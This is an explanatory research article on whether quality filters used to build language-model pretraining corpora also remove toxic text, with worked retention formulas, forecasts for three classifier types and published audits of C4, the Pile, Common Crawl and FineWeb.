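# Does Quality Filtering of Pretraining Text Also Filter Out Toxicity, and What Does That Do to Model Safety?

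## Quality filters, toxicity filters and the safety outcomes at stake

Quality filtering is a step in preparing a large language model's training text. Developers score pages from the public web and discard those that look like spam, gibberish or badly formed prose. They could easily assume that this step also removes insults, threats and pornography, which many people consider bad text too. If it doesn't, the model may learn from more toxic text than they think.

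### From web pages to training data

A language model estimates which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next in a text. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its errors in predicting the tokens of a large corpus. Shorter stages follow, including safety training, which teaches the model to avoid harmful output, for example by supervised fine-tuning (showing it good answers to copy) or preference optimisation (training it towards the better of two answers).

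Much of the corpus usually comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of website snapshots that has been running since 2007. The raw text is full of menus, boilerplate, keyword lists and duplicate pages. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, started from 96 snapshots and had 36 trillion tokens after basic filtering, 20 trillion after removing duplicates and 15 trillion after applying further rules. They suggest that unnatural text hurts a model because few later uses involve such text. Filtering too hard can leave too little text to train on.

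Most filters give each document a score and use a threshold to decide whether to keep it. One FineWeb rule drops a page if 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation, which removes about 10% of tokens. Penedo and colleagues found 16 candidate rules of this sort, trained small models on the text that each one left, and adopted the three that raised benchmark scores the most. Those benchmarks test knowledge and common-sense reasoning. None of them measures toxicity, so the procedure did not select for or against removing it.

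The choice of threshold can matter as much as the score. FineWeb-Edu, a stricter selection from FineWeb, keeps 1.3 trillion tokens at a threshold of 3, while a threshold of 2 on the same scores keeps 5.4 trillion, according to *GneissWeb* (2025). *The Pile* (2021), an open corpus, uses a rule from OpenAI's GPT-3 that compares each score with a random draw, so a low-scoring page sometimes survives. One setting of the rule kept 59% of the text and another kept 6%. *The Pile* uses a setting that kept 24% because it produced a corpus of the needed size.

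Researchers still disagree about how strictly to filter pretraining data. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) argues for removing bad data at scale rather than selecting a tiny "golden" subset. Mohri and Duchi (2026) go further in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, where their experiments suggest that it is best not to filter at all when compute is plentiful and data is scarce.

### Four ways to filter for quality

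The simplest quality filters are rules about the form of the text, such as the punctuation rule above or a rule in the older C4 corpus that drops any page containing "lorem ipsum". But cleaning pipelines often include a small toxicity filter. The original C4 also discarded every page with a word from a "bad words" list, and FineWeb's basic filtering removes adult websites by address. An audit of a later quality filter therefore has to account for the filters already applied to the pages.

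The other quality filters are classifiers, which learn a score from examples. What separates them is the choice of examples.

A reference-similarity classifier is trained to distinguish trusted sources from ordinary web pages, and is then used to favor pages that resemble the trusted sources. GPT-3's developers used Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit as trusted sources, while Google used Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites for PaLM and GLaM. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) uses the PaLM classifier, which scores documents from 0 (high quality) to 1 (low quality). The researchers discarded documents that scored above a threshold, which they varied from 0.975 down to 0.7. A lower threshold is stricter. They also tested an inverse filter, which removes the documents rated highest in quality, to see what those documents contribute.

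An educational-value filter is trained on a language model's ratings. For FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational quality, using a prompt that focused on grade-school and middle-school knowledge. They fitted a small model to most of those ratings and ran it over all of FineWeb. They kept the pages that scored 3 or more, which contained about 9% of the tokens.

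An instruction-similarity filter selects text that resembles questions with good answers. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for training data usually called DCLM, trained such a filter on about 400,000 documents. Half were positive examples, drawn from the synthetic instruction-following data in OpenHermes 2.5 and high-scoring posts on the Reddit forum r/ExplainLikeImFive. The other half were random web pages. Keeping the top 10% of documents produced a model that scored 41.0 on the benchmark's main index of 22 tasks, compared with at most 37.5 for the same cut with Wikipedia-style or book-style positive examples.

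These scores measure resemblance to a filter's positive examples, not general merit. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) describes a classifier trained on DCLM's recipe that gave well-formed, informative news articles a 0% chance of being high quality. This is probably because news is common among the random web pages used as negative examples and rare among the question-and-answer text used as positive ones. Whether a quality filter removes toxic text therefore depends on how closely that text resembles the filter's positive examples, and toxic text resembles a Reddit forum, a novel and an encyclopedia to different degrees.

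### Toxicity filters and the Perspective API

A toxicity filter is a rule or classifier meant to remove profane, insulting, threatening or sexually explicit text and let everything else through, whereas a quality classifier defines what to keep. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and sorted their filtering into eight strategies, listing quality comparison, toxicity classifiers and word lists separately. Some developers use more than one strategy. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) applied DCLM's quality classifier with a very low threshold, just to catch noise, and then two toxicity classifiers.

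Word lists are crude filters. The C4 list, for example, removes any document that contains a single listed word, whatever the context. Classifiers are generally more accurate. The most widely used in this research is the Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores the toxicity of text from 0 to 1. Perspective API's *How it Works* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that would probably make people leave the conversation, and lists separate scores for insults, threats, profanity, identity attacks and sexually explicit text. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service closes on 31 December 2026, after which nobody will be able to repeat measurements that rely on it.

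In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the tool. It over-flags African-American English, reclaimed slurs and harmless mentions of identity. In Jigsaw's own early tests, it scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. It also misses implicit hate, which requires background knowledge to understand. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues found in *Toxic Bias* that it rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. Hartmann and colleagues also report that it scores only the first 501 characters of an input. This limit is undocumented, and it means that the score for a whole web page reflects only the opening paragraphs.

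Researchers disagree about what a Perspective score means. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, read it as the probability that a text is toxic, because Jigsaw calibrated it. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw calibrated it on a set split evenly between toxic and non-toxic comments, which no real corpus resembles. The objection is strong for web text. If 2% of passages are toxic, a score that means a 90% probability in an even mix means only about 16%, because non-toxic passages outnumber toxic ones by 49 to 1. Perspective scores are better suited to comparing two corpora, or two models, than to measuring how much toxic text there is. Even the comparison is shaky if the two differ in dialect or genre, since the scores' errors differ too.

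### Three outcomes and how researchers test them

Toxic generation is how often a model's own continuations score as toxic. The standard test is RealToxicityPrompts, for which Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from web pages, chosen to cover the whole range of Perspective scores, and cut each in half. The model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each first half, and Perspective scores them. Expected maximum toxicity is the average score of the most toxic continuation for each prompt, and toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or higher. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had a toxicity probability of 0.88 on toxic prompts and 0.48 on non-toxic ones.

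That second figure sounds worse than it is. With 25 attempts per prompt, a 2.6% chance per continuation is enough to produce it, if the chance is the same for every prompt. The metric is useful for finding rare failures but is a poor guide to what a typical user sees. Its results also change over time because Jigsaw retrained Perspective, without announcing every change. When Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the prompts with a later version in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%, according to Hartmann and colleagues. Results from different years are therefore not comparable unless someone rescored them together.

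Toxicity recognition is how well a model tells toxic from non-toxic text. It matters because platforms use language models as moderators. Longpre and colleagues fine-tune each pretrained model on labelled examples and then test it on examples it has not seen. Their measure, AUC-ROC, is the probability that the model ranks a random toxic example above a random harmless one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. Every model gets the same fine-tuning, so systematic differences must come from pretraining. Two of their datasets, ToxiGen and DynaHate, recur below. ToxiGen contains subtle and implicit toxicity towards minority groups, such as stereotypes and microaggressions. DynaHate contains several types of hateful speech, including dehumanisation and derogation, collected in successive adversarial rounds with examples intended to fool a classifier. Both datasets come with their own labels,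 which avoids a circularity in tests of toxic generation, where Perspective may both filter the training data and grade the model.

Response to safety training, meaning how far a given amount of later training reduces harmful output and how much it weakens the model's other abilities, is the hardest of the three outcomes to measure. Gehman and colleagues ran a simple test of it when they continued GPT-2's training on non-toxic web documents. The toxicity probability fell from 0.88 to 0.59 on toxic prompts and from 0.48 to 0.23 on the others. To learn whether filtering changes the response, one would give the same later training to two models that differ only in their pretraining data. One would need to compare their final toxicity as well as the size of the fall, because a model that starts out less toxic has less room to improve.

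Some researchers use steering alongside later training or in place of it. Steering shifts a model's internal activations along a learned direction while it generates text. Gehman and colleagues tried a related method, PPLM, which adjusts those activations using a toxicity classifier. It lowered the figure for non-toxic prompts to 0.17, but it was so slow that they drew only 10 continuations per prompt, which left fewer chances for a toxic one to appear.

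### Why the toxic share matters more than the amount

Suppose a corpus has N tokens, of which T are toxic, so that its toxic share is T/N. A filter keeps a fraction k of all tokens and a fraction j of the toxic ones. Afterwards N × k tokens remain, and T × j of them are toxic:

new share = (T × j) / (N × k) = (T / N) × (j / k) = old share × relative retention

Relative retention, j/k, is the share of toxic text a filter keeps (j) divided by the share of all text it keeps (k). If the ratio is below 1, the filter lowers the toxic share of the corpus. If it is 1, the toxic share stays the same, and if it is above 1, the toxic share rises, even if the filter deletes most of the toxic text. Both j and k must be measured in the same unit, either tokens or documents, because the ratio differs between the two when a filter favours long pages.

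The table applies the formula to a filter as strict as FineWeb-Edu's, which keeps 1.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens. The starting share of 2% and the three retention values are invented for illustration.

| Relative retention | Toxic text kept | Toxic tokens left | Toxic share | Toxic tokens in a 350-billion-token run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 300 billion | 2% | 7 billion |
| 0.5 | 4.3% | 13 billion | 1% | 3.5 billion |
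| 1 | 8.7% | 26 billion | 2% | 7 billion |
| 1.5 | 13% | 39 billion | 3% | 10.5 billion |

In the last row, the filter deletes 87% of the toxic text, but the model still trains on 50% more toxic text than it would have without a filter. This happens because developers usually fix the length of a training run in advance, so a stricter filter changes which text fills the run but not how long it is. Penedo and colleagues compared their datasets on 350 billion tokens each, and Li and colleagues set a token budget for every model size, such as 138 billion tokens for a model of 6.9 billion parameters. The amount of toxic text deleted would matter if a developer trained for exactly one pass over the remaining text, since a smaller pool would then mean a shorter run.

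### The chain of claims

The belief that quality filtering makes models safer, and the worry that it does so at a price, together rest on four claims:

1. Quality filters remove toxic text, in the sense that their relative retention is below 1.
2. A model trained on the filtered text generates less toxic text.
3. The same model is worse at recognising toxicity, having seen less of it.
4. It then responds worse to safety training.

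Each claim can be false while the others are true, and each may be true for one type of quality filter but not another. Longpre and colleagues are usually cited for the trade-off in claims 2 and 3, but they found it with toxicity filters. Their quality filter made models both more likely to generate toxic text and better at recognizing it.

Claim 4 is disputed. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) contradicts it, concluding that cleaning the corpus before training reduces the work needed to align the model later. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from pretraining and found that they could still align the resulting models on medical topics. Their result may not apply to toxicity, which is largely a manner of speaking rather than a body of knowledge like medicine.

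## How quality classifiers score toxic pages

None of the three quality classifiers below was trained on toxicity labels, so a toxic page scores low only if it has something else in common with low-scoring pages, such as broken sentences or sales talk. We can therefore predict, before measuring anything, which toxic pages each filter will let through.

### Google's classifier: resemblance to encyclopedias and books

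The classifier behind Google's GLaM and PaLM models is about as simple as text classifiers get. Du, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *GLaM*, labelled Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites as positive examples and other web pages as negative ones, then trained a linear model to separate them. For speed, they used feature hashing, in which a hash function sends each word (or short run of words) to one of a fixed number of slots. Each slot has a weight, and a page's score is

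score = σ(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

where xᵢ is how often words from slot i occur on the page, wᵢ is the slot's weight, b is a constant and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A slur therefore changes the sum by the same amount whether the writer is quoting it or shouting it.

Training sets the weight of each word. If words occurred independently, the best weight would be the natural logarithm of the ratio of the word's frequency in the positive examples to its frequency in the negative ones. A swear word that appears 20 times per million words in both sets would get a weight of ln(1) = 0 and have no effect on the score. A stock phrase from online shops that is ten times as common on ordinary pages as in the positive examples would get ln(0.1), or about −2.3. Words are not independent, so real weights differ. Still, profanity should lower the score only to the extent that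 the positive examples contain less of it than the ordinary web does, and modern novels contain a good deal of it.

*Data Caricatures* (2025), a study of African American Language in pretraining corpora, rebuilt PaLM's quality classifier from published descriptions, using 250,000 positive and 250,000 negative examples. The positives came in equal parts from Wikipedia, pages linked from Reddit, and Project Gutenberg, which replaced a book collection that was no longer available. Most Gutenberg books are old enough to be out of copyright, and these contain less swearing and explicit sex than modern fiction. Because of this substitution, the rebuilt classifier probably marks profanity down more than Google's does, although both follow the same recipe.

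Like GPT-3's developers, Du and colleagues sampled web pages according to their scores instead of cutting at a threshold, to offset the classifier's biases. The filtered web pages made up only 42% of GLaM's training mixture, while public social-media conversations made up 28% and books 20%. The researchers added the conversations and books separately, so even a filter that removed every abusive web page would not have changed them.

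### DCLM's classifier: resemblance to helpful answers

Li and colleagues built DCLM's instruction-similarity filter with fastText, an open-source tool that averages learned vectors for the words on a page and passes the average to a linear model. Adding pairs of neighbouring words to the single words raised the benchmark index of the language model trained on the filtered text from 40.0 to 41.0. Word pairs probably help because they capture more of a text's format, such as the phrases people use to open an explanation.

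The positive examples vary little in style. For the Reddit half, Li and colleagues paired each question on r/ExplainLikeImFive with its top-scoring answer, requiring at least three comments and an answer score of 5 or more. This selects answers that readers liked but doesn't check their language. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes the full set of positive examples as mostly instruction-and-answer text on many topics, unlike encyclopedias or books. Synthetic assistant answers like those in OpenHermes 2.5 are usually polite, and popular Reddit explanations may be chatty but are seldom abusive. Profanity should therefore lower a page's score more here than in Google's classifier.

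The negative examples had already passed rule-based cleaning, so the classifier learned to separate answers from fairly presentable web prose rather than from gibberish. Li and colleagues kept only the top 10% of documents, which gave a better benchmark index than keeping the top 15% (39.8) or the top 20% (38.7). A middling page fails such a cut. The thresholds that Longpre and colleagues used with Google's classifier kept between 46% and 91% of the C4 corpus, so a middling page often survived. Two filters can therefore treat the same toxic page differently just because one is stricter.

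### Why the filtered corpus does not match the reference text

Both of these classifiers compare web pages with reference text, so one might expect the surviving pages to resemble all of it. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, which researchers from Apple and Oxford presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, shows that they resemble only some of it. An ideal classifier of this kind gives a page x the score

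s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

where p_ref(x) is the probability of x under the reference text and p_web(x) its probability under the unfiltered web. Ranking pages by s is the same as ranking them by the ratio p_ref / p_web. A high score requires a kind of text to be common in the reference set and also rare on the web.

The table applies this to an invented reference set and an invented web.

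| Kind of text | Share of reference set | Share of web | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia-style articles | 60% | 5% | 12 | 0.92 |
| Novels with explicit scenes | 2% | 0.2% | 10 | 0.91 |
| Everyday stories and blogs | 30% | 24.8% | 1.2 | 0.55 |
| Rude banter | 8% | 20% | 0.4 | 0.29 |
| Spam | 0% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

A filter that keeps the top 5.2% of this web retains only the articles and the explicit novels. The filtered corpus contains no stories or banter, which make up 38% of the reference set. Explicit novels and rude banter could both count as toxic, and both occur in the reference set. Explicit novels grow from 0.2% of the text to 3.8%, a relative retention of 19, while rude banter has a relative retention of 0.

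The researchers trained models of 350 million parameters on slices of RedPajama-V2, a web corpus of 32 trillion tokens. They selected the slices using five reference sets, one of which was DCLM's mixture of OpenHermes and Reddit answers. Stricter filtering generally improved accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but prediction error on the reference set first fell and then rose, except when the researchers used ARC-Easy as the reference set. With two of the reference sets, models trained with the strictest filters predicted the reference text worse than a model trained on unfiltered web data.

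*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* then splits one of those two reference sets, the million-document KnowledgePile, into tenths by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, the error on the top tenth fell steadily, while the error on the bottom tenth rose sharply. The filter had discarded the counterparts of the reference documents that most resembled ordinary web pages. The reference set itself does not change. When the paper's summary describes the filter as removing parts of it, this means that the filtered corpus lacks similar text.

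In one experiment, researchers used OpenOrca, a small set of instruction data, to select the top 20% of the web as a large new reference set. They then filtered the web again, keeping the 1% that most resembled that set. A model trained on that 1% reached 53.8% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for a model trained on the reference set itself.

These models were small, and the paper did not measure toxicity. Its argument still suggests that finding toxic text among the positive examples is not enough to conclude that similar pages will survive filtering, because scores also depend on how common such text is on the web and on accidental features such as length. With OpenOrca as the reference set, the classifier gave shorter documents higher scores because OpenOrca's texts are shorter than web pages. Removing the short texts from OpenOrca did not fix this, and the bias disappeared only when the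 researchers also chose shorter negative examples. A short insult could therefore score higher than a long one because of its length alone.

### FineWeb-Edu's classifier: ratings for usefulness in school

The educational-value filter has no reference set, so the ratio argument does not apply to it. Penedo and colleagues gave Llama 3 a prompt with five criteria, each worth a point. A page earns the first point for giving some basic information on an educational topic, even if it also contains advertisements. It earns the second for covering the topic, even if the coverage is superficial or disorganised, and the third for being coherent, suitable for educational use and relevant to school curricula. The last two points are for textbook-like material at grade-school level.

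No criterion mentions insults, sex or hatred. Llama could still have withheld the third point from an obscene page as unsuitable for a classroom, or lowered the page's score without being told to. How often it did either would have to be measured.

To extend the ratings to 15 trillion tokens, the researchers used an existing model, without changing it, to convert each page into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. They fitted a linear regression from embeddings to ratings on 410,000 pages and tested it on another 50,000. They rounded each predicted rating to a whole number, so a prediction of about 2.5 was enough to reach the threshold of 3. On the test pages, the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 82%. If it wrongly kept as many pages as it wrongly rejected, nearly one in five of the pages it kept would have had a Llama rating below 3.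 Some toxic pages could therefore pass the filter even if Llama had rated them below 3.

### Five toxic pages and three filters

The table gives predictions for five kinds of page, based on how each classifier works rather than on measurements. The predictions assume that Google's classifier keeps about half of all pages, FineWeb-Edu keeps pages rated 3 or more, and DCLM keeps the top 10%.

| Page | Google's classifier (GLaM, PaLM) | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM |
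|---|---|---|---|
| Pornographic spam | Discarded | Discarded | Discarded |
| Abusive comment thread | Discarded | Discarded | Probably discarded |
| Chapter of a well-edited novel with profanity and sex | Kept | Discarded | Probably discarded |
| Fluent essay defending a hateful view | Probably kept | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Scholarly article that quotes slurs | Uncertain | Probably kept | Uncertain |

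Pornographic spam is easy to filter out because it consists largely of search terms and links, which are rare in books, school materials and helpful answers. All three filters should discard it as spam, much as they would discard spam about car insurance. FineWeb's blocklist of adult websites will have removed many of these pages earlier. DCLM's developers filtered out some malicious URLs but gave sensitive content no special treatment, so they rely more on their classifier to remove these pages.

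Abusive comment threads are written in the style of online chat. Du and colleagues put comment and forum pages at the bottom of their quality range, and such threads teach nothing that would earn points under FineWeb-Edu's prompt. DCLM's classifier is the most likely to score them well, because half of its positive examples come from Reddit and share some of their vocabulary. But quarrels lack a question-and-answer structure, and casual talk is common on the web, which lowers their ratio.

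The filters differ most on the novel. Its sentences resemble those in the books among Google's positive examples, and the sex and swearing lower its score under Google's filter only slightly because those books may contain them too. Under FineWeb-Edu's prompt, good prose doesn't raise a page's score unless the page has educational content. The DCLM filter's main sources of positive examples include neither fiction nor book prose, so good editing alone is unlikely to put a page in the top 10%.

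The hateful essay is the most worrying case because it can avoid profanity and follow the conventions of serious argument. A linear model of word frequencies could easily score it like any other political essay. FineWeb-Edu's result depends on Llama's judgement. An essay that mixes real history with contempt might earn two points for its topic and miss the third. It would then be absent from FineWeb-Edu but present in the looser release that *GneissWeb* describes, which keeps pages rated 2 or more. DCLM's score depends heavily on format, and an essay that sets out to explain something has a better chance of passing than one that reads like a newspaper column.

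The scholarly article is formal and has little offensive intent, but its specialised vocabulary may be rare in all three sets of training examples. FineWeb-Edu also favours grade-school material, which counts against a difficult text. A word-list toxicity filter would delete the article for its quotations and keep the essay if its author avoided the listed words, which is the reverse of what most people want.

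### Evidence that can test the forecasts

Longpre and colleagues tested Google's classifier by comparing quality and toxicity scores. They found that books score high on both, as predicted for the novel, while academic papers score low on quality, which counts against the prediction for the article. The direct test for FineWeb-Edu and DCLM is an audit that uses a toxicity classifier to measure relative retention.

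Penedo and colleagues also provide two indirect tests of FineWeb-Edu. In the first, they grouped 50,000 pages each from FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu by topic. FineWeb-Edu had a larger share of pages on education and on history, culture and politics, and a smaller share on entertainment, film and theatre. These differences are consistent with the novel being discarded, and they suggest the hateful essay may have an advantage.

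The second test compared models trained on each dataset by their perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu had 14% to 32% higher perplexity on nine sources from the "manosphere", a cluster of largely misogynist online communities. Its perplexity was also 25% higher on a general sample of Reddit and 12% to 26% higher on three ordinary web corpora, so it was worse at predicting informal web text in general. The manosphere results are therefore weak evidence that the filter acted on misogyny specifically. On two collections of academic papers, the model's perplexity was 16% and 28% lower, which supports the forecast for the scholarly article.

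An audit with the Perspective API could miss the hateful essay, because Perspective often fails to detect implicit hate, and could count the article as toxic because of its quotations. A low measured toxic share would therefore be good evidence that the text contains little spam or abuse, but weak evidence that it contains little polite hatred.

The result also depends on which pages reach the filter. Suppose that spam and abusive threads make up 80% of the toxic text in a raw corpus, and novels and essays make up 20%. A filter that keeps half of all text might keep 10% of the first group and 90% of the second. It would then keep 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 90% = 26% of the toxic text, for a relative retention of 0.52. If earlier cleaning had removed nine-tenths of the spam and threads, the same filter would keep 67% of the remaining toxic text, for a relative retention of 1.34. The same classifier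 can therefore lower the toxic share of a raw corpus and raise that of a cleaned one. Longpre and colleagues worked with C4 and the Pile, which had both already had basic cleaning.

### Register, topic and offensiveness

The forecasts differ because a page's register, topic and offensiveness can vary separately. The novel and the comment thread may contain the same swear words in different registers. The essay and the article may share a register and a topic, though only the essay attacks anyone. Google's classifier mostly measures register, through vocabulary. FineWeb-Edu's depends heavily on topic, along with clarity and school level. DCLM's responds to register and answer-like formatting across many topics. Offensiveness affects each score only through its correlation with these other properties.

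Developers could add toxicity as a criterion. Li and colleagues tested AskLLM, a filter in which a language model judges whether a page is suitable for pretraining. Its prompt listed the absence of harmful content among the criteria. Models trained on the pages it selected scored 28.6 on the benchmark index, compared with 30.2 for the fastText filter and 27.5 with no such filter. The two filters differ in too many ways to attribute AskLLM's lower score to the harm criterion.

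A further experiment suggests why developers rarely choose such filters. Li and colleagues had 16 AI graduate students and professors judge how useful about 500 documents would be for training, and told them to check for harmful content such as vulgar language. AskLLM matched the majority verdicts best, with an AUC-ROC of about 82%, while the best and worst fastText filters both reached about 73%. Yet several of the fastText filters produced clearly better models than AskLLM did. Developers who pick a quality filter by its benchmark results are therefore likely to pass over the one that agrees most with human readers, including about what is offensive.

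## Audits of how much toxic text survives quality filtering

Researchers can test these forecasts without training a language model by measuring how often toxic text survives a filter compared with other text. Two audits of reference-similarity classifiers suggest that toxic text survives at least as often as the rest. No published audit appears to make the same comparison for educational-value or instruction-similarity filters.

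### Quality and toxicity scores in C4 and the Pile

Longpre and colleagues scored the documents in both corpora with Google's quality classifier and with Perspective's measures of toxicity, profanity and sexually explicit content. They then divided the average score of each slice of a corpus, such as its most toxic documents or all its books, by the average for the whole corpus. Wikipedia text, for example, had half the Pile's average profanity score and three times its average quality score.

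In one audit, high-toxicity documents had higher quality scores than low-toxicity ones, the opposite of what one would expect. When the researchers grouped the documents by quality instead of toxicity, the high-quality and low-quality groups differed little in profanity, toxicity or sexual content.

A small minority of toxic documents can produce both of these results, which seem to conflict. In an invented corpus of 1,000 documents, 50 have a toxicity score of 0.8 and the rest score 0.2, and 35 of the 50 toxic documents fall in the better half by quality. Toxic documents then have above-average quality, yet the average toxicity score is 0.24 in the better half and 0.22 in the worse half, a gap that would be hard to see on a chart. A filter that kept the better half would keep 70% of the toxic documents and 50% of all documents, for a relative retention of 1.4. Because Longpre and colleagues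 report averages, their analysis cannot be used to distinguish a relative retention of 1 from one of 1.4. It does make a value well below 1 unlikely, since toxic documents would then have had the lower quality scores.

Books explain much of why toxic text survives quality filtering. They were the most toxic domain in the Pile, with substantially more profanity and sexual content than the rest, yet only Wikipedia scored higher on quality. The Pile's books include a general literature collection, classics published before 1919 and unpublished works. Longpre and colleagues point out that books usually consist of meaningful, well-edited sentences but also contain strong language and erotic subjects.

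Toxic documents were also longer, by a factor of about 2.5 in C4 and 3.5 in the Pile, so their share of each corpus is larger when measured by amount of text than by number of documents. If 2% of C4's documents were toxic and each was 2.5 times as long as the average, they would make up 5% of its text.

When the researchers rebuilt C4 from crawls collected in different years, the later versions were slightly less toxic and also scored lower on quality.

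These averages show only what a quality classifier adds after earlier cleaning, which is how developers normally use one. Both corpora had already been cleaned, and the Pile's creators had also left out some sources because they were too toxic or explicit.

### Seven filters applied to Common Crawl

Stranisci and Hardmeier studied which filters developers use against harmful text and whom those filters affect. They reviewed 55 technical reports, taking most from capability and safety leaderboards and the rest from papers that those reports cited. For ten models, including GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Mixtral, they found no description of any such filtering. Reports from around 2021 tended to describe filters in detail, while many later ones offer a sentence or two. Because outsiders cannot audit an undisclosed filter, the researchers rebuilt seven filters from published descriptions.

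The researchers drew five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from Common Crawl's August 2024 snapshot, dropping pages with very few or very short sentences. Software then found people's names and matched them to Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. This produced about 128,000 mentions of identifiable people per sample, and the researchers ran the filters only on text containing those mentions.

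Five of the filters target harm. Two are word lists: the "bad words" list from C4 and a refined version of HateBase, a lexicon of hate speech. The other three are classifiers: Perspective with a threshold of 0.8, an open-source tool called profanity-check, and a fastText classifier previously used for the Dolma corpus. The remaining two filters are reference-similarity classifiers in the style of GPT-3 and GLaM. Each was trained on 50,000 random web pages and 50,000 good examples, taken from Wikipedia for one classifier and from OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, for the other.

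The researchers then counted how many sentences flagged by the harm filters passed each quality filter. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures.

| Positive examples | Sentences kept | Harmful sentences kept | Relative retention | A harmful share of 1% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 85% | 90.5% | 1.06 | 1.06% |
| OpenWebText | 55% | 69.3% | 1.26 | 1.26% |

Both filters deleted some harmful sentences, but fewer than random deletion would have. The harmful share of the text therefore rose, and it rose more with the stricter filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that "quality is not a proxy of safety".

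For the Wikipedia filter, the paper's table gives 90.5% but its text gives 93.5%, which would make the relative retention 1.10. The OpenWebText figure is also somewhat uncertain. The paper reports that this filter kept 55% of sentences, but the removal rates it gives for each group of people imply that the filter kept about 58% of mentions, which would lower the relative retention to about 1.19. All of these relative retention values are above 1.

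A larger problem is what counts as harmful. The removal rates and the number of mentions in each group imply that C4's word list flagged about 2.6% of mentions, while the other four harm filters together flagged at most 1.3%. At least two-thirds of the mentions counted as harmful were therefore flagged because the text contained a listed word. The list's most frequent matches included "sex", "porn" and "nude", which also occur in news and health articles. HateBase's most frequent matches included "married to", which is rarely hateful.

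The three toxicity classifiers also disagreed with one another. Perspective flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check 2,155 and the fastText classifier 2,649. Profanity-check flagged 90% of the sentences Perspective flagged, but only 35.8% of those the fastText classifier flagged. An audit using only one of them could have found a different relative retention.

The sample also leaves out abuse aimed at a private person or an unnamed group, unless the text mentions someone in Wikidata. It leaves out spam that names nobody, too, and a quality filter would probably remove more of that. The rebuilt classifiers are crude because they use feature hashing with only 1,000 slots. Many unrelated words share each weight, so a slur may affect the score the same way as a dozen ordinary words. A developer's full-size classifier could behave differently. The results are good evidence that filtering for resemblance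 to trusted sources does not guarantee the removal of harmful text, but weaker evidence that it raises the harmful share by any particular amount.

### Whose names the filters remove

Stranisci and Hardmeier also divided the mentions by gender and origin. Their "post-colonial" group includes some ethnic minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table shows the percentage of each group's mentions that each filter removed.

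| Filter | Western women | Post-colonial women | Western men | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 4.2 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| HateBase word list | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| profanity-check | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| fastText classifier | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Perspective | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Quality filter, OpenWebText | 33.1 | 33.4 | 44.6 | 42.6 |
| Quality filter, Wikipedia | 12.7 | 11.2 | 15.1 | 17.2 |

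Every harm filter removed the highest percentage of mentions from either Western women or post-colonial women. Profanity-check removed mentions of Western women about four times as often as mentions of Western men. Occupation is part of the reason. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, but it was not among the five most common for Western women in the unfiltered samples. Model was similarly over-represented as an occupation among the post-colonial women whose mentions the filters removed.

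Both quality filters removed mentions of men more often than mentions of women, while C4's word list did the opposite. Women made up 21.5% of mentions in the unfiltered samples. By the paper's figures, their share would rise to about 24.7% after the OpenWebText filter and fall to about 21.2% after C4's word list. The OpenWebText filter would change representation more because it removes much more text.

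The researchers warn against explaining the losses among men as a side effect of removing harmful text, because the quality filters were poor at finding such text. Wikidata lists more men than women and more Westerners than people of other origins, so the estimates for post-colonial women are based on the fewest mentions.

### Toxic pages in Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb

Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, measured the toxic share of whole corpora by prompting OpenAI's GPT-4o to label a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. The prompt covers five kinds of harm and separates toxic pages, which promote or inflict a harm, from topical ones, which discuss it. For example, a page that romanticises suicide is toxic, while a guide for people recovering from addiction is topical.

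| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic: hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Toxic: ideological harm | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Toxic: sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Toxic in any category | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Topical in any category | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

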